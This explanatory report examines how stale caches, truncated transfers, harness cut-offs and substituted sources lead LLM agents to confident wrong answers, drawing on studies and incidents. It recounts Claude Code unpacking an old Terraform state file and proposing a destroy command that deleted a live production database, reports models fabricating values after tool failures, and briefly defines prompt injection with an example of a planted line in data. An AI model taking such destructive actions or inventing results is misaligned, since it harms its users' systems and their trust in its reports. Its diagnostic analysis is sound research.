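# Stale, truncated and substituted data in AI agents: how they cause confident errors and how to detect them

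## How faulty data reaches an agent without an error

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that calls tools, such as a web search, a database query or a file reader, and acts on what they return. *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) gives the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The agent's answer therefore depends on the returned data, which can be out of date, incomplete or from a different source than the one the agent attributes it to. In all three cases the tool call can appear to succeed, so the agent receives no error message and presents a wrong answer as sound.

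An agent's model writes a request for a tool call, and a program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, describe the harness as the code that runs the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Tracing a wrong answer also means examining both.

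The model may not read exactly what a tool call returned, because the harness converts the result to text and often shortens it. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) distinguish the result that a tool produced from the result that the harness delivered. They also note that a run log records what the harness delivered, so someone investigating a failure can't tell from the log whether data was lost before it was recorded.

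### The path of one web request

Suppose an agent must count the recalled products in a list that a retailer publishes on the web. The list has 10,000 rows, one for each product, and 1,200 of them are marked as recalled. The agent asks its harness to fetch the list.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the domain name in the web address into the numerical address that the network needs. The software that looks up names usually keeps each answer for a period that the domain's operator sets, called the time to live (TTL), before looking the name up again. If the retailer moves its list to a new server, some requests will keep reaching the old one until the TTL expires. A configuration mistake or an attacker can also point the name at a different machine, so substitution can happen before any data is transferred.

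Next the harness connects to the server. If the connection is encrypted, the server presents a certificate, which links a domain name to the server's public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The certificate is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures the client's software accepts. A client that checks certificates properly refuses a server without a valid one for the domain name. A valid certificate does not show that the server holds the right list, because the retailer's own test server may have one too.

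The server then sends its response, which consists of a status code (200 means "OK"), headers and the data itself. The headers describe the response, for example its length, type or age. A client can use the stated length to detect that a transfer broke off. Under *HTTP/1.1*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for web transfers, a response is incomplete if it is shorter than its stated length. The server can instead send the data in chunks and close with a chunk of size zero, in which case a missing final chunk shows that the transfer broke off. Some responses have neither a stated length nor chunks and end when the connection closes. The client then counts whatever has arrived as complete unless the connection itself reported an error, so a list cut off at row 1,000 can pass for the whole list.

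Clients have not always enforced these rules even where they could. Stenberg (2021), a former developer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, recalled that strict checks led to a fair number of bug reports. Widely used web components left out the final chunk, and compressed pages were often sent with the wrong length. His team decided it could not impose the strict checks on users.

The transfer rules also don't detect missing data when a server deliberately sends only part of what was requested. Dip and colleagues asked public research APIs, which programs use to query a service, for more records per page than the APIs allow. Of the 14 APIs the researchers could test, 6 sent fewer records than requested, with status 200 and no error.

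A program can check whether two copies are identical by comparing their digests, which are the short fixed-length outputs of a hash function. A digest changes if any byte of the input changes. The reference digest must come from the correct data, because a digest computed from only the first 1,000 rows will match a copy truncated to those rows.

The response may come from a cache, which stores earlier responses and serves copies of them instead of reading the source again. *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, calls a stored response "fresh" as long as its age, the time since the source server generated or last confirmed it, is below its permitted lifetime. The server can set the lifetime in a header, and if it doesn't, the cache may estimate one. Neither the age nor the lifetime depends on whether the source has changed. If the retailer permits 24 hours,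 a cache stores the list at 9 a.m., and the retailer adds recalls at 10 a.m., the copy will lack those recalls but still count as "fresh" for another 23 hours.

In the caching standard, a response is stale once it has outlived its permitted lifetime, even if it still matches its source. In this report, stale data means data that was correct when copied but no longer matches its source, whether or not its permitted lifetime has passed.

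Agents' own tools also keep caches. The documentation of Anthropic's *web fetch tool*, which retrieves web pages for the Claude models, warns that the content may not be the latest version at the address. Caching is on by default, and Anthropic recommends switching it off only when the user asks for current content or the source changes quickly, because a fresh fetch takes longer. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a case in which Claude insisted that the official documentation of Slack, the workplace messaging service, gave limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters, when the real limits were 201 and 20,000. Claude's links led to the right page, and repeating the research with other models did not help. The writer names the cache as the most likely cause, which is plausible but unproven.

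Many web pages contain little text until a browser runs their scripts, so a tool that doesn't run scripts receives a nearly empty page. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by rhyannonjoy, describes a test in which fetching a long programming tutorial returned only its title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu. Claude recognised that the instructions were missing, but missing data is harder to recognise when a list is cut off after a complete row.

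The harness must also fit the text to a length limit, because a model can take in only a limited amount and every token (a word or fragment of a word) costs money. Anthropic's tool has a setting for this limit and cuts off any text beyond it. With the limit at 5,000 tokens, rhyannonjoy's page ended in the middle of a link, before the tutorial had begun. Sehgal and colleagues explain that such a cut keeps the start of a result and deletes whatever comes late in it. Their agent looked for the causes of faults in recordings of a Linux system. One field of the tool results reached the model in only 4.7% of calls, while another field in the same results reached it in 99.3% because it came earlier in the text.

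A newer version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lets the model write code that filters a page before any of it enters the model's context. This could work well for the recall count, because the code can keep the marked rows and drop the rest. But code that looks for "recalled" will drop a row that reads "recall in progress", and the model will never see the row that would have revealed the mistake.

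The model receives a piece of text and a few details about it. Anthropic's tool supplies the address, the content and the retrieval time. The retrieval time does not show when the retailer last changed the list, and the address does not show which machine answered, because it is the address that the harness requested.

### Wrong in time, extent or origin

The three faults differ in what they get wrong about the data.

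- Stale data is wrong in time. It was correct when someone copied it, but it no longer matches its source.
- Truncated data is wrong in extent. A part arrives without a sign that the rest is missing.
- Substituted data is wrong in origin. It comes from a source other than the one the agent believes it is reading.

Each of them gives the agent a different count of recalled products:

| What the agent receives | Rows | Recalled products | Fault |
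|---|---|---|---|
| The current list | 10,000 | 1,200 | None |
| An old copy | 9,700 | 1,100 | Stale |
| The first 1,000 rows | 1,000 | 45 | Truncated |
| A test server's list | 10,000 | 300 | Substituted |

The agent counted correctly each time, and a user who does not know the true figure has no reason to doubt the wrong answers of 1,100, 45 or 300. The test server's list even has the right number of rows. The agent also cannot correct the count from the short list by scaling it up, because recalls are not spread evenly. The first 1,000 rows hold 45 recalls rather than the 120 an even spread would give, so scaling up gives 450, which is still far from 1,200.

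A single copy of the data can be both truncated and stale. Suppose a transfer to a cache breaks off after 1,000 rows on Monday, and the cache serves that fragment to the agent on Friday, after further recalls. The caching standard allows a cache to store an incomplete response only if the cache records it as incomplete, and forbids using it to answer a request for the whole response. But the cache cannot detect the truncation if the original response had no stated length and was not sent in chunks, and the connection reported no error. Fetching the data again fixes the staleness, but the new copy will also be truncated if the transfer breaks off in the same way.

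### What makes a failure silent

A fault in the data becomes a silent failure when the tool call appears to succeed, the result is inadequate for the task, and nobody adequately informs the user or the agent of the limitation. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) sets out these conditions for its audit of scientific tools in the ToolUniverse environment.

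Whether partial data is adequate depends on the question. The first 1,000 rows of a 10,000-row table are enough to check whether the product in row 12 is under recall, but not to calculate a total. A one-line note such as "rows 1 to 1,000 of 10,000" can disclose the truncation. The data is still incomplete, but the failure is no longer silent, although the agent may ignore the note.

A faulty response often looks successful only because it has status code 200, which is weak evidence. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent a commercial service several versions of one query with a filter for company size. When the size range was written as the service expects, "51,200", it returned 28,417 results. With a hyphen instead of the comma, it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size filter. Both responses had status 200, but in the second case the service had evidently dropped the filter.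 Such a result can be current, complete and from the right source, so silent failures include more than stale, truncated and substituted data.

A loud failure reaches the agent as an explicit error, such as a timeout, a missing page or a rejected certificate. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that people and systems using the agent's output can recover if it reports that the data is unavailable. They are much less likely to recover from a confident false value, because they do not know that anything is wrong.

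Repeating faulty data differs from hallucination, in which the model invents content that no source supplied. The agent that reports 1,100 recalls is repeating its tool result faithfully, so a reviewer who compares the answer with the result will find that they agree. The distinction is less clear when the result is unusable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a query for an account balance that returns the status "ok" and a few garbled characters. A model that answers "$4,182.30" has invented the figure. The researchers also count it as fabrication when a model repeats the garbled characters as the balance or reads missing data as zero. In those cases, both the tool and the model contribute to the error.

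Prompt injection is text in the data that works as an instruction to the model, such as a line in the product list telling the agent to report no recalls. Someone usually has to plant it, whereas stale and truncated data need no attacker and substituted data often involves none. Injection and faulty data can occur together, since whoever swaps a page can also write instructions into it. But removing every instruction from the test server's list would still leave the agent with 300 recalled products.

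## Stale data: cached copies, old observations and outdated records

Data is stale if its source has changed since the data was retrieved, however old the data is. A table of 2010 census results saved in 2012 still matches its source, but a stock count that a shop's website returned a minute ago may already be wrong.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, apply the same test to results that an agent has already read, and count a result as stale if the same read would now return something different. An agent therefore can't tell from a copy alone whether the copy is stale. It needs a fresh read to compare with the copy, a notice that the source has changed, or at least an estimate of how often the source changes.

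Copies persist in several places, and different things eventually replace or remove them:

| Where the copy is | What normally replaces or removes it |
|---|---|
| Web or DNS cache | Its time to live (TTL) runs out |
| Cache of tool results | Its TTL runs out, or a rule deletes it after a change |
| The conversation | Often nothing, until the conversation ends or the harness shortens it |
| Long-term memory | A later update, if the memory system recognises it as one |
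| An internal document | A person who edits it |

The same value can pass through several of these places. An agent may fetch a price from a web cache, keep it in the conversation for an hour and then save it to long-term memory, where it no longer has a TTL.

### The chance that a cached read is stale

The chance that a cache with a TTL returns stale data depends on how often the source changes and how old the copy is. Suppose a shop's stock count changes at random, an average of λ times per hour, and a cache keeps each copy for T hours. If the changes are independent, the chance that none occurs within t hours is e^(−λt). A copy of age t, where t is at most T, is therefore stale with probability 1 − e^(−λt).

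If reads fall evenly over the TTL, every age between 0 and T is equally likely. The chance that a cached read is stale is then the average over all these ages:

P(stale) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

If the stock changes every four hours on average, λ is 1/4 per hour. With a four-hour TTL, λT is 1 and the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.368) = 0.368, or about 37%. With a fifteen-minute TTL, λT is 0.0625 and the result is about 3%.

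| TTL | Chance that a cached read is stale | Chance just before the copy expires | Fetches per day under constant demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3% | 6% | 96 |
| 1 hour | 12% | 22% | 24 |
| 4 hours | 37% | 63% | 6 |
| 24 hours | 83% | over 99% | 1 |

For short TTLs the chance is roughly λT/2, so halving the TTL halves the stale reads but doubles the number of fetches.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and real systems often break them:

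- The copy was correct when the cache stored it. If it came from another cache, it may already have been hours old, and the chance is higher.
- Changes arrive at random at a constant average rate. If the stock changed exactly every four hours, a four-hour TTL would give 50% instead of 37%.
- Reads fall evenly over the TTL and are no more common at busy times. A shop usually sells most when most people are asking about its stock. If the same six changes a day all fall within twelve opening hours, and so do the reads, the figure for a four-hour TTL rises to about 57%.
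- A change never restores an earlier value. If a customer buys the fifth item and returns it, the old count of five is right again, but the formula still treats the copy as stale.
- Nothing removes the copy before its TTL runs out.

The result is also the chance that the value is outdated, not the chance that the answer is wrong. If the count drops from 212 to 211, an agent that reads the old copy can still correctly say that the product is in stock.

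### Caching the results of tool calls

A harness can store the result of a tool call and reuse it when the agent makes the same call again. How long the stored result is safe to reuse depends on the tool. The result of a calculation never goes stale, but the status of an order can change within minutes. A tool that sends an email has to run every time.

*Tool Cache Agent*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes a system in which a language model writes the caching rules. The model labels each tool as reading or changing data. It sets a time to live (TTL) for the results of tools that read data, and for each tool that changes data, it lists the stored results to delete afterwards. For example, when the agent deletes order 17, the cache also deletes its copy of that order. Deleting a copy because its source has changed is called invalidation.

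To test the rules, the researchers replayed 582 tool calls from 115 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. Invalidation reduced the number of calls that returned wrong results from 35 to 6. Shorter TTLs would have been a poor substitute. Order details had a TTL of one hour, but at the reported average of 0.7 seconds per call, the replay would take about seven minutes, so no copy would have expired before it ended.

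The six remaining errors came from hidden dependencies. One tool changed the items in an order and, as a side effect, the customer's record. The tool's inputs did not include the customer's number, so the invalidation rule had nothing to match and the old customer record stayed in the cache.

The error rate in a real shop would probably be higher than about 1%. In the replay, every change came from the agent's own tool calls, so the cache could react to it. Customers and staff also change orders through websites and other software, and rules that react only to the agent's calls will miss those changes.

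### Caches that match similar questions

A semantic cache reuses a stored answer even if the new question only resembles an earlier one. It converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches for stored questions with similar embeddings. This works well for two phrasings of a question about the capital of France, but it fails when the right answer depends on something not stated in the question.

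If an engineer asks on Monday what happened to a cooling machine "yesterday", and asks again on Tuesday, the first question is about Sunday and the second is about Monday. But the wording is identical, so the embeddings are too, and the cache returns Sunday's events both times. The stored answer is wrong on Tuesday even if Sunday's record hasn't changed, because "yesterday" now means Monday.

Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, built a cache that handles dates before it compares questions. It serves an agent that answers questions about industrial equipment, and it sorts each question into one of four classes:

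- Volatile questions ask about the current state of a machine. They bypass the cache.
- Static questions don't depend on time, such as which faults a sensor can detect. The cache searches for similar stored questions.
- Relative questions contain phrases such as "yesterday" or "last week". The cache converts the phrase into actual dates and then treats the question as anchored.
- Anchored questions name a fixed period. The cache looks for a similar stored question whose period is compatible.

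A second model then scores how well each stored question matches the new one, and the cache reuses an answer only if its question scores at least 0.92. In the researchers' tests, the agent typically answered about 30 times faster when the cache had an answer.

Sorting by date solves only part of the problem. In a test with 80 questions, the cache returned a stored answer 36 times, and 9 of those answers belonged to a different question. In one case, the new question was about the tonnage readings of two chillers in the first week of December 2020, but the cache returned the load percentage of one chiller in June 2020, with a score of 0.97. The classifier could not convert phrases such as "June 2020" into dates and treated questions containing them as static, which may be why the different months did not prevent the match.

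A stricter threshold would not have helped much. The wrong match scored well above 0.92, and the cache was already failing to answer 21 of the 48 questions for which it held a suitable answer. Merchant and colleagues propose extracting details such as the machine, the sensor and the period from each question. The cache would first look for a stored question with exactly the same details. If it found none, it would search by similarity, but only among stored questions with overlapping details. If sharing a machine counts as overlap, this second search could still return an answer about the right chiller in the wrong month.

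### Old results in the conversation

Even without a cache, an agent accumulates copies of data, because each tool result becomes part of the conversation, which the harness usually sends to the model again at every step. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a web shop. The agent reads a configuration file that sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, because the conversation still contains the old threshold.

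The researchers tested several remedies on ConcordBench-Pioneer, a set of 40 tasks. They took questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from several documents, and saved the documents as files. In each task they replaced one or more key facts with plausible false ones, such as a different year or name. After the agent read an altered file, the benchmark restored the original text. The agent could have read the file again but had no particular reason to. Its final answer counted as correct only if it matched the original facts.

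They compared four ways of handling the change:

- The harness leaves the old result in place and does nothing.
- The harness adds a one-line alert that names the changed file.
- The harness offers a tool that shows the old and new text side by side, and blocks the final answer until the agent has looked at the latest changes.
- The harness repairs the conversation itself. The researchers' system, Concord, replaces the old text if the change is small. If the change is large, it removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again.

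As a control, they also ran the tasks with the original files in place from the start.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old result left in place | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 1.66 million |
| Old and new text shown | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 2.65 million |
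| Conversation repaired | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1.42 million |
| Control, no change | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.92 million |

When the harness did nothing, the models gave between 16 and 25 wrong answers out of 40, although they could answer every question from the original files. Some of the correct answers may have come from the models' training, because HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia. A model has no such knowledge of private data like a shop's configuration.

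The alert helped mainly when the agent then reread the file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it did so, but in only 6 of the 22 in which it did not. Showing the old and new text worked better but used far more tokens, partly because agents called the comparison tool repeatedly. Repairing the conversation used fewer tokens and was more reliable, since the model no longer had to choose between two versions.

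The perfect score depends on Concord detecting every change. The prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool, so it would miss a change made by another program. The benchmark has only 40 tasks and covers only local files. Concord also repairs the tool result but not the summaries or plans the agent has already made from it. Correcting those may require replanning as well as a refresh.

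### Long-term memory

Many agents save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. These notes often have no expiry time, and new information can make a note stale without referring to it. For example, a user who said they cycle to work may report months later that they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a bike route.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise such cases. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios with three questions each. Each scenario places the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all. In half of the scenarios, the new information concerns the same fact as the old, such as when a user from Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, it concerns a different fact that affects the old one, like the broken leg.

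The best of the existing models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Its score depended heavily on how the question was put:

| Type of question | Example | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | The user cycles every day, so plan the bike's maintenance | 30% | 14% |
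| Depends on the current fact without mentioning it | Suggest a commute for this week | 71% | 55% |

The model could usually identify an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but usually accepted the same fact when the question assumed it. This matters because people who ask for help rarely question their own assumptions. Other models did much worse. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 15.7% overall.

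The scores for related facts are harder to interpret. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be travelling, and a cautious model could reasonably withhold that conclusion, so some failures may reflect weak evidence in the scenario.

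Dedicated memory software did not solve the problem. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems Chao and colleagues tested, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that asked about the old fact or took it for granted. When a question took the old fact for granted, the answer was wrong 99% of the time even though the new information had been found. LightMem rarely retired old notes. The old note usually came up when the new information arrived, but the system marked only 3.3% of these notes as needing an update.

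The researchers then built CUPMem, a prototype that marks older notes as stale when new information arrives that makes them invalid. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, the overall score rose from 8.7% to 68%. The result is promising, but the researchers tested the prototype only on their own benchmark. On questions that depended on the current fact without mentioning it, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory software.

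An outdated record can cause errors even when the model also has the current one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer. In the first version, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the second, an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. On 74 questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had chosen the outdated fact.

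Part of this effect may come from the models relying on their training, rather than from how they handle time. The benchmark's facts are invented, and the outdated version is often the one that is true in the real world. For example, the current statement names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated one names Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it. Both models are also small, and the larger one made far fewer mistakes.

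Outdated notes also affect what agents do with their tools. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) set tasks in which a user gave a value, revised it in a later session and then asked for something that required the latest value. They compared several kinds of memory using GPT-4.1 mini. With a memory that searched all past notes by similarity, the agent succeeded on 70% of customer support tasks, 35% of IT operations tasks and 45% of personal assistance tasks. With a memory that overwrote the old value with the new one, the rates were 95%, 75% and 100%.

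The search retrieved the latest value in 55 tasks, but the agent used it in only 30 of them. The second number may be slightly higher, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had reformatted. Combining the two kinds of memory gave worse results than overwriting alone, because the search brought the old values back.

Overwriting stored values can introduce errors when values arrive out of order. For example, if an agent imports an old email today, the address in it may replace a newer one. A memory system can avoid this by storing the date from which each fact applies and marking old values as superseded instead of deleting them.

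### Documents that nobody updates

An agent can also read the latest version of a document correctly and still get outdated information. For example, a company's internal guide may describe a server that engineers replaced last year. Comparing the agent's copy with the guide won't reveal the error, because the guide itself no longer matches the system it describes.

Amazon has confirmed one incident of this kind. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AI tools had contributed to outages on the company's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), the newspaper had seen an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version without that reference. Amazon disputed the report, stating that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate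 advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki."

In the same statement, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its systems for letting a user's error spread too far. Both explanations can be true, because outdated advice can lead to a mistake and missing safeguards can turn that mistake into an outage. Amazon did not publish the advice or the wiki page, so it is unclear whether the tool repeated an outdated instruction or drew a wrong conclusion from it. The case shows that outdated documentation can mislead an engineer through an AI tool, but not how often this happens.

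A TTL does little to prevent errors from outdated records, because a fresh read returns the same outdated page. The last-edit date is a weak clue, since an old page may still be accurate and a recent edit may only have fixed a typo in an outdated one. When the agent can look up a fact directly, such as a server's current settings, it is better to query the system itself and use the document only as background.

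### Between checking and acting

Even with caching switched off, a result can be correct when the agent reads it and stale by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent checks that a product is in stock, asks the user for approval and places the order twenty minutes later. If the stock changes every four hours on average, the chance of a change in those twenty minutes is 1 − e^(−1/12), or about 8%.

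Rereading the stock count just before ordering leaves less time for it to change, but it can still change before the order goes through. To avoid acting on an outdated count, the shop's system has to check the condition when it carries out the order, for example by accepting the order only if the count still matches the one the agent read. If the count has changed, the order fails with an explicit error, and the agent can start again with current data. Web servers can offer similar checks through validation headers.

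The gap is an old problem in ordinary software. In October 2025, it contributed to a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. No AI agent was involved. AWS used automated programs called Enactors to update the DNS records of its database service DynamoDB. Each Enactor applied a plan that listed the network addresses to use.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that one Enactor was running slowly and still working through an old plan. It had checked earlier whether the plan was still valid, but that result was stale by the time it applied the plan. According to AWS, the old plan then overwrote a newer one. A second Enactor's clean-up process deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date. Because the plan was in use, deleting it removed every network address for the service in the Northern Virginia region.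 Systems that tried to connect to the service's public address there began to fail, and the automation could not repair the records without human help.

If the DNS system had accepted a plan only when no newer one was in place, it would have rejected the old plan. The eventual failure was easy to notice because connections broke. An old plan that pointed to working but outdated servers could have gone unnoticed for longer.

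An AI agent was involved in a similar failure at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the failure in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to set up a new website on AWS. The agent worked with Terraform, a tool that records the cloud infrastructure it manages in a state file and relies on that file to decide what to create or delete.

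Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates, so he told Claude to delete only those.

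While Claude was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied an archive with the old state file to the new computer and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. Claude then proposed deleting the remaining duplicates with "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev let it run because he thought the file still listed only the duplicates, but it now listed the live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers.

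The database held two and a half years of coursework, including more than 1.9 million rows in one table. The deletion also removed the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The old state file still described the live platform accurately enough for Terraform to find and delete it. The stale information was the much newer assumption that the current state file listed only duplicates, which stopped being true when Claude unpacked the archive. Neither account makes clear whether Claude relied on that assumption or failed to consider what the new file contained.

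Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude. He had let the agent run commands without asking for permission, and he had ignored its earlier advice to keep the two projects separate. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for confirmation. That list would have shown the live database, but the command ran with automatic approval. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage so that every computer uses the same one, and he now reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

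## Truncated data: partial results and shortened tool output

An interrupted web transfer is only one cause of truncated data. Three other kinds of loss happen while every part of the system works as designed:

| What happens | Does repeating the tool call recover the rest? |
|---|---|
| The source sends only the first page of a list, or a limited number of records | No. The agent has to request the next page or narrow its search |
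| The harness shortens the result before the model reads it | No. The harness cuts the new result in the same place |
| The harness condenses earlier parts of the conversation | Yes for data the agent can read again, but not for something a user said once |

### What a partial list cannot show

An agent that has only the first 1,000 rows of the retailer's list can confirm a recall it finds there, but it can't rule out a recall for a product missing from those rows. It can conclude that a record doesn't exist only if it received the complete data.

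| Claim | Do the first 1,000 rows support it? |
|---|---|
| The product in row 12 is under recall | Yes |
| At least 45 products are under recall | Yes |
| Exactly 45 products are under recall | No |
| The product in row 7,412 is not under recall | No |
| The latest recall was in March | Only if the list starts with the newest recalls |

Suppose customers ask about individual products, and the agent answers "not under recall" whenever it finds no recall for that product in its rows. The first 1,000 rows contain 45 of the 1,200 recalls, so the agent gives the wrong answer for the other 1,155, or 96% of recalled products. Across all 10,000 products it is still right 88% of the time, because most products are not under recall. Someone who tests the agent on a few random products could easily conclude that it works.

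### Pages and caps at the source

Many services send long lists in pages. The first response contains, for example, 100 records and a marker for the next page, and the client keeps requesting pages until a response has no marker. With a cap, the service sends at most a fixed number of records per query and offers no further pages. To get the rest, the agent has to split the query, for example by year, so that each part stays below the cap.

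Paging only helps if the agent asks for the next page. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to seven online services, including code hosts and project trackers. Results exceeded a budget of 8,000 tokens in 28% of calls that fetched proposed code changes and in 37% of calls that listed a project's "epics", its largest units of work. The agents could have requested the rest, but none of them did in any of the logs.

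The logs come from a single piece of software. Two other teams contributed figures from their own agents, but these did not confirm the finding about paging. The finding also doesn't show how often the agents needed the remaining results, since an agent that has already found the right item has no reason to fetch more.

If agents read only the first page, a service could put the most relevant items at the top. Petrova and colleagues tested this idea on 500 real software problems, each with a known file that needed changing. A word search produced up to 50 candidate files for each problem, and the researchers compared six ways of ordering them. The best one, which favoured files whose names shared words with the problem description, put the right file first for 35.8% of the problems, compared with 24.2% for the search tool's own order.

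When five models had to pick the right file in 100 of the tasks, the better order changed their accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points in either direction, which could be due to chance. Petrova and colleagues conclude that the right item has to be on the first page but that its position there hardly matters.

The prompt may have favoured this result, because it included an instruction to ignore the order. It also stated that the right file was in the list, so the test doesn't show what a model does when the file is missing. The file would often be missing, since the word search missed it in 221 of the 500 tasks.

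### Missing data in scientific tools

Singh and colleagues looked for silent failures in ToolUniverse, which gives AI agents access to scientific databases and software. To query a database, an agent calls a wrapper, a small program that turns the call into a request to the database's API. Both the wrapper and the API can return less data than the database holds.

The researchers picked 63 databases and other resources at random. For each one, the coding agent Cursor read the documentation, release notes and bug reports, and looked for places where the website, API and wrapper were inconsistent. It then wrote a test question for each suspected failure, followed by four more if the first confirmed the failure and two more if it didn't. Another agent, Antigravity, answered the questions using ToolUniverse, and Cursor judged the answers.

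Two of the researchers then checked 15 of the 63 resources by hand, reviewing 198 test cases and repeating the calls themselves. Their paper describes the choice of these 15 once as random and once as based on documented signs of failure. If the researchers chose resources that already looked faulty, the share of failures would be higher than in a random sample.

The researchers confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 arose in the APIs and 25 in the wrappers. The other 14 include limits of the databases, misreadings by the agent and three cases the researchers could not classify. Missing data or fields was the most common problem, with 38 occurrences.

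The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) holds more than 61,000 records of biological structures, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000 rows, so even the broadest search covers less than 2% of the archive. Singh and colleagues use this case to show how an agent can present capped results as the full set. The agent also misjudged whether paged results from the European Union's register of clinical trials were complete.

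Sometimes every record arrives, but each is missing a field. The API of BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, returns measures of how complete and how contaminated a genome is. The agent's wrapper for the API drops these, so the agent can't use them to tell a good genome from a poor one.

An empty result can be even more misleading than a short one. When asked to find studies with "FDAAA 801 Violations" in the US register ClinicalTrials.gov, the agent searched for that whole phrase. The search returned nothing because the correct term was just "FDAAA 801", the name of a law on reporting trials. In another test, a trial had no results yet. The register's website stated this clearly, but the wrapper returned only a success status and an empty field, which could equally have meant that the results had been lost in transmission.

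The 91 failures make up 46% of the 198 test cases, but this is not a failure rate, because the test cases came from a search for likely failures. The researchers warn that the proportions are not representative of silent failures in general, and they do not consider their list exhaustive for the 15 resources.

### Cutting a result at a fixed length

Even if the source sends everything, the harness may cut the result before the model reads it. Many tools return their results as JSON, a text format that gives each value a name, or key. Suppose a tool lists the programs on a server, with the percentage of processor time each one uses. Programs that started recently come first, followed by those that were already running:

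```
{"started":[{"name":"backup","cpu":3},{"name":"mailer","cpu":2}],"running":[{"name":"shop","cpu":91},{"name":"db","cpu":4}]}
```

This text has 124 characters. If the harness keeps only the first 80, the model receives:

```
{"started":[{"name":"backup","cpu":3},{"name":"mailer","cpu":2}],"running":[{"na
```

Both recently started programs arrive intact, but both programs that were already running are missing, including the shop, which uses 91% of the processor. The text is no longer valid JSON because its brackets never close. Ordinary software would report an error when trying to read it, but a language model can read the fragment like any other text. If the two lists were in the opposite order, the same cut would keep the shop and remove the recently started programs.

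The harness can avoid this by removing whole records from each list until the text fits:

```
{"started":[{"name":"backup","cpu":3}],"running":[{"name":"shop","cpu":91}]}
```

This version has 76 characters, is valid JSON and keeps part of both lists. But two records are still missing, so the harness should add a note such as "1 of 2 shown", which takes a few more characters. Cutting by record can also drop the important record. If the database had come before the shop in its list, the model would have received the database but not the shop.

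### A harness that deleted a third of its results

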